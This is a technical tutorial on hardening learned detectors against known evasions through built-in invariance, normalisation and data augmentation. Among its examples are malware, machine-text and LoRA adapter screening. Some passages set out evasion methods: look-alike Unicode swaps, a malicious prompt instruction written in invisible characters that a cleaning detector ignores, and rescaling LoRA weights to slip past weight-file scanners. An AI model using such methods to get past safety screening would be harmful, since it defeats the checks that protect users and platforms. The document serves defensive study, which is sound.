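# Built-in invariance and data augmentation as defences for learned detectors against known attack transformations

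## Detectors, attack transformations and the two defences

A learned detector is a trained model that gives each input a score and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. Companies, schools and security teams use such detectors to find malware, machine-written text, generated images, malicious prompts and tampered model files. People who want a flagged item to get through usually change it in a way that keeps it useful to them, such as renaming parts of a program or rewording a text, and send it again. Many of these changes are well known, and a defender who knows one can prepare for it by building the detector so that the change cannot affect the score, or by training the detector on examples that have already been changed in that way.

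### Scores, thresholds and error rates

*Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a malware detector as a function f that takes a file and returns a score between 0 and 1, loosely the probability that the file is malicious. Feature extraction turns the file into a list of numbers, and a classification function turns that list into the score. Drebin, a detector for Android apps, uses a list of ones and zeros. One entry is 1 if the app requests permission to send text messages, and others cover hardware, system calls and network addresses. MalConv, a neural network for Windows programs, takes in raw bytes and learns its features during training. Both detectors flag a file x when f(x) ≥ τ, where τ is the threshold.

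The choice of τ determines how many innocent items the detector flags. Suppose a defender has 1,000 human-written and 1,000 machine-written texts. She sets τ at the fiftieth-highest score among the human texts, so the detector wrongly flags 50 of them (assuming no ties), a false positive rate (FPR) of 5%. If 800 of the machine texts also reach τ, the true positive rate (TPR) is 80%, and the full result is "80% TPR at 5% FPR". If an attacker then alters the machine texts and only 350 of the altered texts reach the same τ, TPR drops to 35% at the same FPR.

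A TPR means little without a fixed FPR, since a detector that flags everything has a TPR of 100%. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of more than six million machine-written texts, compared twelve text detectors at 5% FPR and found that one commercial product, ZeroGPT, had an FPR of at least 16.9% at every threshold. Even at 5% FPR, most flags can be wrong. If 100 of 10,000 essays are machine-written, a detector with 80% TPR at 5% FPR correctly flags 80 essays and wrongly flags 495, so about six of every seven flags are mistakes.

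### Attack transformations and orbits

An attack transformation changes an input in a way that preserves what the attacker needs but may lower the detector's score. These needs differ by field. A Windows program must still run, so the attacker can add code or rename sections but cannot overwrite bytes at random. An attacker can add dead code to the end of a PDF file without breaking it. A text must still read the same to a person.

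One common attack transformation swaps letters for look-alikes. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, gives the Latin letter a (U+0061) and the Cyrillic letter а (U+0430) different numbers, though most fonts draw them identically. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) gives the example of "paypal" with the Cyrillic letter in place of the Latin one, which looks the same to a reader but is a different string to a program. In the RAID tests, look-alike swaps cut the accuracy of Originality, a commercial detector, from 85.0% to 9.3%, but that of GPTZero, another commercial detector, only from 66.5% to 66.2%. The definition needs the word "may" because a transformation can also raise a detector's accuracy. When Dugan and colleagues replaced words with synonyms, the accuracy of a detector built on the RoBERTa language model rose from 56.7% to 79.4%.

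The attack parameter is the setting that fixes one instance of a transformation, such as the angle of a rotation or the choice of which letters to swap for look-alikes. Each setting produces a version of the input, and the input's orbit is the set of all versions that the listed transformations can produce. If the only listed transformation swaps the two forms of a, the orbit of "paypal" has four members, because each of its two a's can take either form. Adding the Cyrillic look-alike for p makes sixteen. A page with 200 swappable letters has 2<sup>200</sup> versions, more than 10<sup>60</sup>, so no defender can list them all or train on more than a tiny fraction of them.

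The defender considered here knows the transformation but not the parameter that the attacker will pick. For example, she knows that the attacker will substitute look-alike letters, and may have the attacker's program, but doesn't know which letters will change. This assumption is generous to the defender, but Li and colleagues concluded from their survey that effective defences often require knowledge of the attacker's set of possible changes. Such knowledge doesn't guarantee success. In the contest described in *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), every team had the code for all eleven attacks, and look-alike letters still gave the lowest average detection rate of the eleven.

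### Where a defence can act

A defender can intervene at the input, in the structure of the model, or in the training data.

She can undo the transformation at the input, before scoring. Normalisation is a preprocessing step that maps all inputs in an orbit to one fixed representative, their canonical form. The Unicode Consortium publishes such a procedure for look-alike characters. For ordinary left-to-right text, it splits accented characters into letter and accent, deletes invisible characters, replaces each remaining character with the prototype listed for it in a table, and then splits accented characters again. Both spellings of "paypal" become the same string, which the Consortium calls a skeleton. Running the procedure on a skeleton changes nothing, as expected of a canonical form.

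In the structure, she can arrange the computation so that all members of an orbit must receive one score. With the four-member orbit of "paypal" it would be enough to score all four spellings and average the results, since the average is the same whichever spelling arrived. Longer texts and continuous transformations call for other methods of building invariance, which need no such enumeration. The property itself has a short definition. A detector f is invariant to a set S of transformations if

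f(g(x)) = f(x) for every input x and every g in S.

*Training or Architecture?* (Gandikota, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) adds the requirement that the equation hold for every setting of the model's weights. The invariance is then built in, because it follows from the model's structure whatever the training. Exact normalisation also meets this requirement. If c maps every member of an orbit to the same canonical form, then c(g(x)) = c(x), so any model that receives only c(x) gives x and g(x) the same score. Exact normalisation at the input and invariance in the structure therefore count as one defence here.

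A structure that merely favours an invariance does not count as built-in invariance. *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos, 2021) measured how far a network's internal representation moves when an image shifts. It found a vision transformer slightly more tolerant of shifts than a convolutional network, even though convolutional networks apply the same small filter across a whole image and are reputed to tolerate shifts. For most transformations, the training images mattered more than the architecture.

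In the training data, finally, she can leave the detector's design alone and change its examples. Data augmentation means training on copies of the data transformed with sampled attack parameters. Ordinary training picks the weights θ that minimise the average of a loss L, a measure of how wrong the score is for an item x<sub>i</sub> with the correct label y<sub>i</sub>. Augmentation averages over transformations as well:

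$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \; \mathbb{E}_{g \sim D}\big[\,L(f_\theta(g(x_i)),\, y_i)\,\big]$$

Here m is the number of training items, and D is the distribution from which the defender draws g. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, showed that augmentation amounts to averaging over orbits and that this reduces the variance of what the model learns. Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, point out that practitioners usually cannot compute the inner average in full. Practitioners instead draw n transformations and average over those, which explores only part of the orbit.

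Adversarial training replaces the average with a maximum by training on the transformed copies that the current detector handles worst. Finding the worst copy exactly is as hard as computing the full average, so practitioners also approximate the maximum. In their comparison, Gandikota and colleagues drew ten random rotations of each image and trained on the worst one, which raised the training effort about fivefold.

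### A guarantee and a tendency

Built-in invariance can guarantee that, if the equation holds, the score is the same for every choice of parameter, so the defender does not need to know which one the attacker used. The unchanged score may still be wrong. A detector that gives every input a score of 0.5 is perfectly invariant but useless, and an invariant detector that misses the original item also misses every transformed version in its orbit. TPR at fixed FPR therefore remains the measure of whether the detector works.

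Augmentation gives a model a tendency towards invariance, learned from examples. The model's average loss can be low even if it does badly on a few transformed versions of an input, and an attacker needs only one of them. Gandikota and colleagues trained a network on randomly rotated copies of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and tested it at every whole degree of rotation. It classified 76.0% of images correctly on average across angles, but only 44.7% correctly at every angle. The first figure roughly describes accuracy against an attacker who makes one blind attempt, while the second is closer to accuracy against one who can query the detector and keep trying. Adversarial training raised the second figure to 50.2% but lowered accuracy on unrotated images from 85.5% to 69.3%.

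The guarantee's first limitation is that it requires an exact description of the transformation. The skeleton procedure covers only the look-alikes in its table, so a letter missing from the table gets past the defence, and the Unicode Consortium warns that the table may change between versions. With images, the gap can be subtler. A computer that rotates a picture has to fill in a new grid of pixels, and there are several methods for doing so, all of which count as "rotation". One of the networks that Gandikota and colleagues built turned each picture to a standard orientation before classifying it. It got 68.6% of images right at every angle when the test rotations used one common method and 34.6% when they used a cruder one.

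Exact invariance may also remove information that the detector needs. Bouyahia and colleagues give the example of handwritten digits, where a half turn makes a 6 look like a 9. With augmentation, the defender can avoid this by sampling only small rotations, for instance up to 30 degrees. Exact invariance can't be limited in this way, because if a 30-degree turn never changes the score of any image, six such turns never change it either, and the 6 and the 9 must score alike. Look-alike tables have the same problem because they treat two characters as equal whenever a chain of resemblances connects them, and the Consortium accepts that the test is sometimes too inclusive as a result. Its procedure also deletes the invisible zero-width non-joiner, which an attacker could easily use to disguise text but which is also the only difference between the Persian for "names of" and the Persian for "a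 letter". Mapping a Cyrillic letter in an English word back to its Latin look-alike also removes a clue, since the mixture of alphabets is itself suspicious.

Augmentation requires much less than built-in invariance, because the defender only needs a way to generate samples. No one can write down the set of all paraphrases of a paragraph or name its canonical member, but a paraphrasing model can produce as many examples as the defender has the resources to generate. Gandikota and colleagues favour built-in invariance, but still call changes to training the best generic option for transformations that are complex or hard to characterise. However, augmentation covers only what the defender sampled. They demonstrate this most clearly with PointNet, a network that recognises objects from sets of 3D points. They trained it on objects at various sizes and tested it at nine scales, from a thousandth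 to a thousand times the original size. For comparison, they built in a rescaling step that divides each object's coordinates by the average distance of its points from the origin, so that the scale factor cancels.

| Scales sampled in training | Rescaling built in | Accuracy at original size | Average over tested scales | Worst case over tested scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.25 | no | 86.0% | 24.1% | 0.0% |
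| 0.01 to 100 | no | 82.4% | 48.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.001 to 1,000 | no | 30.7% | 41.1% | 2.3% |
| none | yes | 86.1% | 86.1% | 86.1% |

Even when trained on the widest range of scales, the augmented network still failed in the worst case, and it lost most of its accuracy on objects of ordinary size. Scaling is about as favourable to built-in invariance as a transformation can be, since one division removes it, and object recognition has no attacker who adapts. The table therefore shows how large the gap between the two defences can be, and the usual gap may be smaller.

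A new transformation means more work for the defender under either defence. With augmentation, she must obtain a generator, draw new samples and retrain. The best entrants in Dugan and colleagues' contest caught 97.7% of machine-written texts across the eleven known attacks at a 5% false positive rate, but the organisers said it was unclear whether such results would extend to other paraphrasing models. With built-in invariance, the defender must find an exact description of the new transformation, if one exists. She can also use both defences on the same transformation. For rotated three-dimensional objects, Gandikota and colleagues got 73.5% from a network that aligned every object in both training and testing, and 78.5% when they trained on random rotations and aligned the objects only at test time.

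## Listing the transformations and deciding which defence each allows

Some transformations allow built-in invariance, but others allow only augmentation. The defender therefore starts by listing the transformations she expects attackers to use, then chooses a defence for each one.

### What to record about each transformation

She can describe an entry by answering five questions:

1. What does the transformation change?
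2. What must it preserve for the attacker?
3. What values can the attack parameter take?
4. Does some setting of the same transformation restore the original?
5. What happens when an attacker applies it twice, or combines it with another entry?

An entry such as "typos" is too vague to build a defence on. *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020) defines each text transformation by a pattern, a replacement and a limit on the number of uses. One example deletes common words such as "the" or "are". With a limit of one, "They are at school" can stay unchanged or become "They at school" or "They are school". A limit of two also allows "They school".

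In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) require that an altered item still do its job and look plausible to a person who inspects it. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave identically, so they settle for a suite of tests that both versions must pass. They also ask which ordinary preprocessing would remove the change. One early attack on Android detectors added permission requests that the app never used. A defender can remove these by filtering out unused permissions, a normalisation step that takes little computation.

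The attacker's needs also limit the parameter range, since a photograph darkened to solid black is useless to him. Even modest ranges can do a lot of damage. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) report in their *TSS* paper that random brightness changes of up to 40% cut a leading classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

Li, Rimanic and colleagues classify image transformations by whether applying one twice always equals applying it once with another parameter. A transformation can meet this condition without being reversible. Two Gaussian blurs equal one stronger blur, for example, but no blur undoes another. In theory, rotation meets the condition and is also reversible, since turns of 10 and 20 degrees make a turn of 30 and turning the picture back restores it. On a pixel grid, however, it fails the condition because each turn introduces a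 small error. Combinations of different transformations also need checking. The notation of Zhang and colleagues lets each character take part in only one transformation, so "nice" can become "pleasant" but the vowels in "pleasant" cannot then swap places, although a real attacker could make both changes.

### Four kinds of transformation

The answers place each entry in one of four kinds.

| Kind | How to recognise it | Examples | Available defence | What the defence guarantees |
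|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Another setting restores the original | Reordering neurons, rotating an image | Built-in invariance | The same score at every setting (only approximately for pixel images) |
| Reducible to a standard form | A fixed rule maps every version to one form | Look-alike characters | Normalisation | The same score for every version the rule covers |
| One-way | The attacker can add but not remove | Adding code to a program | Monotonic detector | The change cannot lower the score |
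| Lossy or open-ended | Information disappears, or nobody can describe all the results | Compression, paraphrase | Data augmentation or adversarial training | Nothing beyond the detection rate measured in tests |

Reordering neurons matters to a defender who scans model files for tampering. If an attacker swaps two neurons in the same layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, the file changes but the network computes exactly what it did before. Swapping the neurons back restores the original file. A layer of 100 neurons has more than 10<sup>157</sup> orderings.

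When a text contains look-alike characters, the defender may not be able to tell which letters the writer first typed, but the Unicode Consortium's skeleton procedure works without that information.

For a one-way change such as adding code, the defender only needs to ensure that the change never lowers the score, because an attacker gains nothing from raising it. Exact invariance would be the wrong goal, since a harmless program would have to score the same as that program with a virus attached. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) define robustness as requiring only that a flagged program remain flagged after any change on the list.

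The kind of transformation can depend on who the attacker is. Gimenez and colleagues point out that off-the-shelf tools can add sections to a Windows program, while removing the functions it imports from the system requires its source code. Someone who rents malware from its author usually has no source code and so can only add imports. The guarantee fails against the author, who can also remove them.

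### Why compression and paraphrase rarely allow exact invariance

JPEG compression describes each small block of an image by a set of numbers and rounds them, more coarsely at lower quality. Suppose one setting rounds a certain number to the nearest 8 and another rounds it to the nearest 10. The second setting alone turns 14 into 10. If the attacker uses the first setting and then the second, 14 becomes 16 and then 20. A detector that is exactly invariant to both settings must therefore treat 10 and 20 alike. It must also treat 20 and 30 alike, because 26 becomes 30 under the second setting alone, but 24 and then 20 under both. Similar steps link all the other multiples of 10, so the detector can no longer use this number. If the same happens to the other numbers, the detector has little information left to distinguish a photograph from a generated image.

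Compressing every incoming image at one fixed quality does not solve the problem. If the defender rounds to the nearest 10, an untouched 14 reaches the detector as 10, but a 14 that the attacker has already rounded to 16 reaches it as 20. Fixed compression does work if the attacker has only one setting and the defender applies that same setting to every input, because rounding to the nearest 10 twice gives the same result as rounding once. This exception is why the table's last row is a rule of thumb.

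Paraphrase has no such rounding rule, but small shifts in meaning add up over a chain of rewordings. As with repeated small rotations, an exactly invariant detector would have to give the first and last texts in the chain the same score. A defender who instead tries to define which texts are close enough in meaning to count as versions of each other faces a problem no easier than the original task, as Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) proved in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. A distance measure that always put items with the same label closer together than items with different labels would already give her a perfect detector, because she could label any new item correctly by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

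Training can still bring the scores of paraphrases closer together. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) does this for guard models, which screen text for harmful content, and their verdicts flip less often when someone rewords the text.

### Checking that the label survives

Both defences assume that the transformation doesn't change the correct label. If it does, augmentation trains the detector on wrong labels, because each transformed copy keeps the original's label. Built-in invariance forces the detector to give the original and the transformed version the same output, so it must get at least one of them wrong.

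Whether a label survives depends on the task as well as the transformation. *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification* (2022) gives the example of inserting random words, which usually leaves a text's topic unchanged but can make a grammatical sentence ungrammatical. In detection, whether the label survives can also depend on the item's original class. A machine-written essay is still machine-written after a language model paraphrases it, but the label "human-written" becomes doubtful if the model paraphrases a student's own essay. A defender who augments with paraphrases should therefore decide separately what to do with each class.

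For built-in invariance, she can calculate the cost of a failed check. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, show that the best an invariant model can do is to give each orbit the label that covers most of its probability. It gets the rest wrong. For an orbit O whose items z have probability p(z) and correct label y(z), the unavoidable error is

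$$k(O) = \min_{y} \sum_{z \in O,\; y(z) \neq y} p(z)$$

and the model's total error is at least the sum of k(O) over all orbits.

Suppose a detector receives only the sender's name, and 980 of 1,000 messages come from the real "paypal" while 20 are frauds with a Cyrillic letter in the name. After normalisation, all 1,000 names are the same string, so the detector must flag all of them or none. Flagging none gives the lowest error, 2%, but a TPR of zero. The defender can restore the lost information by also giving the detector a count of the letters that normalisation replaced, and constraining the detector so that a higher count never lowers the score. This replaces exact invariance with a one-way guarantee, since replacing more letters with look-alikes may raise the score but can't lower it.

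Wang and colleagues tested the bound on printed digits, using a network with built-in invariance to quarter turns and mirror images. Since 6 and 9 share an orbit, the theoretical limit on accuracy was 50% on those two digits and 90% overall. The network scored 63.1% on sixes, 76.2% on nines and 92.5% overall, compared with 96.6% for an ordinary network. They suggest the invariant network exceeded the limit because a rotated 9 differs slightly from a 6 in some fonts.

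A transformation can pass the label check and still be a poor candidate for invariance. In another of their experiments, a simulated robot had to push one object left and another right. The two sides of its workspace were different shades of grey, so no mirrored scene called for a conflicting action. But a controller with built-in mirror symmetry succeeded in only 71.5% of trials, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary one, because the symmetric controller couldn't tell left from right directly and had to learn to use the shades instead.

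The defender can run her normalisation step over labelled data and look for good and bad items that become identical. Finding none is weak evidence that the step never merges the two, since a sample seldom contains two members of the same orbit. She should also transform some items at the extremes of the parameter range and have someone label the results afresh. For malware, Li and colleagues note in their survey that either analysts or a sandbox, which runs the file in isolation, can do the labelling.

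### When the set of changes is too large

Research on image classifiers provides the best-known example of a failed label check. For years, researchers trained models to ignore any change to an image below a fixed size, assuming that small changes never alter what the image shows. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) had described a failure in which the true label changes but the model's answer does not. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, a workshop paper by Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), describes a classifier of handwritten digits that first turns every pixel black or white, whichever is nearer, which is in effect a normalisation step. This removes most small changes, but it can also remove the difference between a 1 and a 4 if someone draws the extra strokes faintly enough.

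Tramèr and colleagues measured the problem on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. For each of 100 test images, they searched for a similar training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. They then altered the test image towards that digit without changing any pixel by more than a fixed limit, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Forty people labelled a mixture of original and altered digits. The alterations changed people's labels in 21% of cases at a limit of 0.3 and in 37% at 0.4. When one of the researchers edited images by hand at the 0.4 limit, people's labels changed in 88% of cases.

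They then measured how often models agreed with people on the images whose label had changed. At a limit of 0.3, an undefended network agreed in 33% of cases, while a network with adversarial training at that limit never did. They also tested a model mathematically proven to be at least 87% accurate under any change up to 0.4. It agreed with people on about 60% of all 100 automatically altered images and 12% of the handmade ones. The proof was correct, but it measured accuracy against the original labels, even where people now saw another digit.

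The sample was small, since 33% means seven of 21 images. The 2019 paper had also found 0% agreement for its undefended network at this limit, so the gap depends partly on the choice of comparison. A series of networks that the team trained with limits from 0 to 0.4 is more convincing, because agreement with people fell as the limit rose. Ordinary test accuracy did not reveal the fault because MNIST digits are centred and clean, which lets a model rely on crude cues such as the number of bright pixels, a fairly good sign of an 8 within MNIST.

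When Tramèr and colleagues augmented the adversarial training with small rotations and shifts, the networks agreed with people more often, but those trained with large limits still did worse than an undefended network.

Later work has tried to separate the changes that alter the label from those that don't. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) found that doubling the permitted change per pixel from 8/255 to 16/255 in standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 photographs reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 81.1% to 64.9%. They argue that this happened partly because images that had begun to look like deer were still labelled "frog" in training. Their method alternates between altered images that still look like the original, which keep its label, and images that drift towards another class, for which the network is allowed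 to partly change its answer.

Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, added 500 label-changing digits, newly labelled by ten people, to adversarial training. The network then classified 79.0% of ordinary attacks and 71.0% of label-changing ones correctly, compared with 88.9% and 57.9% after adversarial training alone. An undefended network scored 0% and 80.0%, so the trade-off between the two kinds of attack remained. The human labels were essential, because retraining an ordinary network on such digits with the original images' labels cut its accuracy on normal digits from 99.9% to 7.9%.

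Even the usual limit for CIFAR-10 may be too large. Addepalli and colleagues treated changes of up to 8/255 as invisible and therefore safe. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images on which an attack within that limit fooled their best model. They judged that 727 no longer fitted their label. The raters were three members of the research team and GPT-4, so the exact share is uncertain. For networks that classify the nodes of a graph, *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) measures the share of a model's robustness that lies beyond the point where the true label changes. This requires a known rule for the true label, which is available for simulated data but not for a detector's real traffic.

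Built-in invariance can make a detector miss an attack if the transformation it ignores can turn a harmless input into a harmful one. Suppose a prompt detector deletes invisible characters before scoring, but the chatbot behind it receives the original text. An attacker can then add a malicious instruction written entirely in invisible characters to a harmless prompt without changing its score. The defender can close this gap by giving the chatbot the same cleaned text that the detector scores.

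### Five transformations of a Windows program

A defender might have a malware detector that examines a program's sections (the blocks that make up the file) and the system functions the program imports. The last of the five transformations on her list is packing, which compresses or encrypts a program so that its real code appears only when it runs.

| Transformation | Kind | Does the label survive? | Decision | Left uncovered |
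|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing imports in another order | Reversible | Yes | Count imports and ignore their order | Nothing |
| Renaming sections | Reducible | Yes | Delete the names before scoring | Nothing, but a clue is lost |
| Replacing a system function with an equivalent | Reducible | Yes, if the two are truly equivalent | Add the two counts together | Pairs missing from her list |
| Adding sections and imports | One-way | Yes for malware, not always for harmless programs | Monotonic detector | Attackers who can remove imports |
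| Packing | Open-ended | Yes | Unpack where a tool exists, otherwise augment | Unfamiliar packers |

Some of her decisions discard useful information. For example, deleting section names removes the characteristic names that certain packers leave. She accepts the loss because an attacker can change a name in seconds. The merged count comes from Gimenez and colleagues, who use the functions CreateFile and CreateFileEx as their example. Replacing one with the other lowers one count and raises the other by the same amount, so the sum doesn't change. For packing, she must include packed copies of harmless programs in the training data. Otherwise the detector may learn that packing itself is a sign of malware and flag all legitimate software that is packed.

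She then checks the entries in combination. The first four work together, since an added import raises a merged count and an added section loses its name like any other. But packing can lower the counts the monotonic detector relies on, because a packed program usually shows only a few imports. The guarantee in the fourth row therefore holds only against attackers who do not pack their programs, or whose packing she can undo before scoring.

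She records three things her defences do not cover: packers for which she has neither an unpacking tool nor training samples, equivalent functions she has not paired, and malware that its author rewrites from source code. She has no guarantee against any of them, and can find out how many such files she would catch only by testing on them.

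## Building in invariance to reversible transformations

Counting a program's imports makes a detector ignore their order in one step, but invariance to most reversible transformations takes more work. The task is easier when the defender's list of transformations forms a group, which means that each transformation can be undone by one on the list, and that applying any two in a row has the same effect as applying a single one on the list. An item's orbit is the set of versions these transformations can produce from it. In a group, any version of an item can be turned into every other version, so orbits never overlap and each item belongs to exactly one. A detector can therefore give each orbit its own score without assigning two scores to the same item.

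A defender can make a detector invariant to a reversible transformation by averaging its scores over all transformed versions of an item, mapping each item to a canonical form, using only features that the transformation doesn't change, or tying the detector's weights together so that the transformation doesn't affect its output. Detectors that read other models' weight files illustrate all four approaches well, because those files have reversible transformations that are exact apart from rounding.

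### One adapter, many files

Fine-tuning adapts a large model to a new task by changing its weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) does this while training and storing far fewer numbers. A LoRA file, called an adapter, stores two thin matrices, B and A, and the model adds their product BA to one of its original weight matrices. If that matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, an adapter of rank 8 (eight columns in B, eight rows in A) stores 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. People share adapters on public websites, and some adapters make a model do things that the site forbids. A detector that takes the weights as input can screen uploads without running them.

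An attacker can rewrite such a file without changing what the adapter does. For any invertible matrix G with as many rows and columns as the rank,

$$(BG)(G^{-1}A) = BA$$

The pairs (B, A) and (BG, G⁻¹A) can contain completely different numbers, but the model behaves identically with either. Converting one pair into the other requires no retraining and very little computation.

In the smallest example the rank is one, so G is a single number. Take B = (3, 4)ᵀ and A = (1, 2), where ᵀ means that B is a column. Their product is

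$$BA = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 6 \\ 4 & 8 \end{pmatrix}$$

An attacker who picks G = 10 stores 10B = (30, 40)ᵀ and A/10 = (0.1, 0.2) instead. The norm in the table below is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The leading left singular direction is the output direction in which a matrix acts most strongly. Here every output is a multiple of (3, 4), so this direction is (0.6, 0.8).

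| Quantity | B and A | 10B and A/10 | 100B and A/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of the first matrix | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Norm of the second matrix | 2.236 | 0.2236 | 0.02236 |
| Ratio of the two norms | 2.236 | 223.6 | 22,360 |
| Norm of the product | 11.18 | 11.18 | 11.18 |
| Leading left singular direction | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |

Multiplying one matrix by 10 and dividing the other by 10 raises the ratio of their norms 100-fold but leaves their product unchanged, including its norm and direction. If a detector relies on the raw entries or on a quantity like this ratio, an attacker can use this rescaling to change the detector's inputs without changing the product.

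Suppose the defender augments with scale factors from 0.1 to 10. For this adapter, the ratios in her training data run from 0.02236 to 223.6. An attacker who picks a factor of 100 produces a ratio of 22,360, a hundred times the largest one in training. The detector might still score the file correctly, but nothing in its training ensures that. If she widens the range, he can pick a larger factor, up to the limit of the number format. PointNet showed the same weakness in the scaling experiment described earlier.

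### Averaging the score over the orbit

For a finite group S with |S| members, the defender can replace a detector f with

$$F(x) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{g \in S} f(g(x))$$

If the attacker submits h(x) instead of x, each term f(g(x)) becomes f(g(h(x))). Applying h and then g is the same as applying a single member of S, and as g ranges over the group, so does the combination. The sum therefore contains the same terms in a different order, and F does not change.

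This method suits sign flips best. Choosing G = −1 turns (B, A) into (−B, −A), so the orbit has two members and the defender runs f twice. Quarter turns of an image require four runs, and the orderings of 100 neurons require more than 10<sup>157</sup>. For large groups, the defender can average over a random sample instead, but then she loses the guarantee of exact invariance.

Unlimited computing power would not make averaging work for scale factors. Suppose the defender averages over factors from 0.1 to 10. If the attacker has already multiplied by 100, the defender's copies have total factors from 10 to 1,000, so she averages over a different set of files and gets a different score. Any finite range has this problem, and an average cannot give equal weight to every factor from zero to infinity.

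Averaging can also lower a correct score. A detector trained only on upright images might give a generated image 0.9 when it is upright and 0.1 when it is rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The average is 0.3, so the detector would miss the image at a threshold of 0.5. Gandikota and colleagues point out that a defender can add averaging to a trained network at test time. A defender who does this should at least choose the threshold again using averaged scores, but training with averaging in place is safer.

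### Mapping to a canonical form

The method that Gandikota and colleagues propose, which they call an orbit mapping, uses one member of the orbit instead of all of them. The defender chooses a rule E that gives every version z of an item a number, and keeps the version with the highest:

$$h(x) = \arg\max_{z \in O(x)} E(z), \qquad F(x) = f(h(x))$$

Here O(x) is the orbit of x, the set of all versions of x that the attacker's transformations can produce. All versions in an orbit share that orbit, so they have the same canonical form. The method is practical when the canonical form can be computed without searching the orbit. For example, subtracting the mean from a list of numbers gives the version with mean zero, which works if the attacker can add a constant to every number, and sorting the list works if the attacker can reorder it.

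For rotated images, Gandikota and colleagues compute the direction in which the picture gets brighter, average it over two circles around the centre, and turn the picture until the average points upwards. This adds little computation but lowers accuracy where the original orientation was informative. On CIFAR-10 photographs, which are mostly upright, alignment cut accuracy on unrotated images from 94.0% to 88.0%, while the share of images classified correctly at every angle rose from 1.3% to 68.6%. On photographs of skin lesions, which have no natural upright orientation, accuracy on unrotated images fell only slightly, from 93.8% to 93.3%, and the share correct at every angle rose from 82.5% to 88.0%.

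The defender usually needs to train on canonical forms as well. When Gandikota and colleagues aligned pictures only at test time, a CIFAR-10 network trained on randomly rotated photographs classified 52.2% of them correctly at every angle, compared with 71.1% when they aligned the pictures in training too. The earlier results for three-dimensional objects showed the opposite, so the defender has to try both.

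For LoRA adapters, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, compute a canonical form from the singular value decomposition (SVD) of the update. This decomposition writes BA as a sum of components σ<sub>k</sub>u<sub>k</sub>v<sub>k</sub>ᵀ, each with an output direction u<sub>k</sub>, an input direction v<sub>k</sub> and a strength σ<sub>k</sub>, called a singular value. Multiplying out BA first would create the huge matrix that LoRA exists to avoid, so they work from the thin matrices:

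1. Split each thin matrix into directions and sizes, B = Q<sub>B</sub>R<sub>B</sub> and Aᵀ = Q<sub>A</sub>R<sub>A</sub>. The columns of each Q are perpendicular and have length one, and each R has only as many rows and columns as the rank. This is a QR decomposition.
2. Multiply the two small matrices to get M = R<sub>B</sub>R<sub>A</sub>ᵀ.
3. Decompose M into ÛΣV̂ᵀ by SVD, with the singular values in descending order.
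4. Recover the full directions as U = Q<sub>B</sub>Û and V = Q<sub>A</sub>V̂.

In the rank-one example, R<sub>B</sub> is 5 and R<sub>A</sub> is 2.236, so M is 11.18. For the rescaled file, R<sub>B</sub> is 50 and R<sub>A</sub> is 0.2236, and M is again 11.18 because the attacker's factor of 10 cancels in the second step.

For an update with n rows, m columns and rank r, the computation grows as (n + m)r² + r³ instead of nmr. With 4,096 rows and columns and rank 8, that is about 256 times less computation. Han and colleagues timed the shorter method at 0.8 milliseconds and a direct SVD of the full update at 73 milliseconds, with almost identical results.

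### Ties and sudden jumps

Putting an item into canonical form means choosing one of its transformed versions, but for some items several versions tie. In a picture of a plain disc, the brightness directions average to zero, so every rotation is equally good and the defender needs a second rule. Near-ties, where the average is very small, are more common, and a little noise or pixel rounding can then determine the picture's final orientation.

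The SVD determines each pair of singular vectors u and v only up to a shared sign, because (−u)(−v)ᵀ equals uvᵀ. One possible convention is to make the entry of u with the largest absolute value positive. Under this convention, a tiny change in the input can nearly reverse its canonical form. For example, u = (0.708, −0.706) stays as it is, but if a small change turns it into (0.706, −0.708), the convention flips it to (−0.706, 0.708).

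No sign convention can avoid such jumps. If u turns continuously through half a circle, it ends at −u. A canonical form that never jumped would have to turn with it and end at the opposite of where it began. But u and −u are in the same orbit, so they must have the same canonical form. Averaging f(u) and f(−u) avoids this problem because the average changes smoothly whenever f does. Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2024), in *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks*, use both methods. They divide a vector by its length to remove a positive scale factor. For signs, where a canonical form is more complex to compute, they add the outputs for the vector and its negative, which is practical because there are only two versions.

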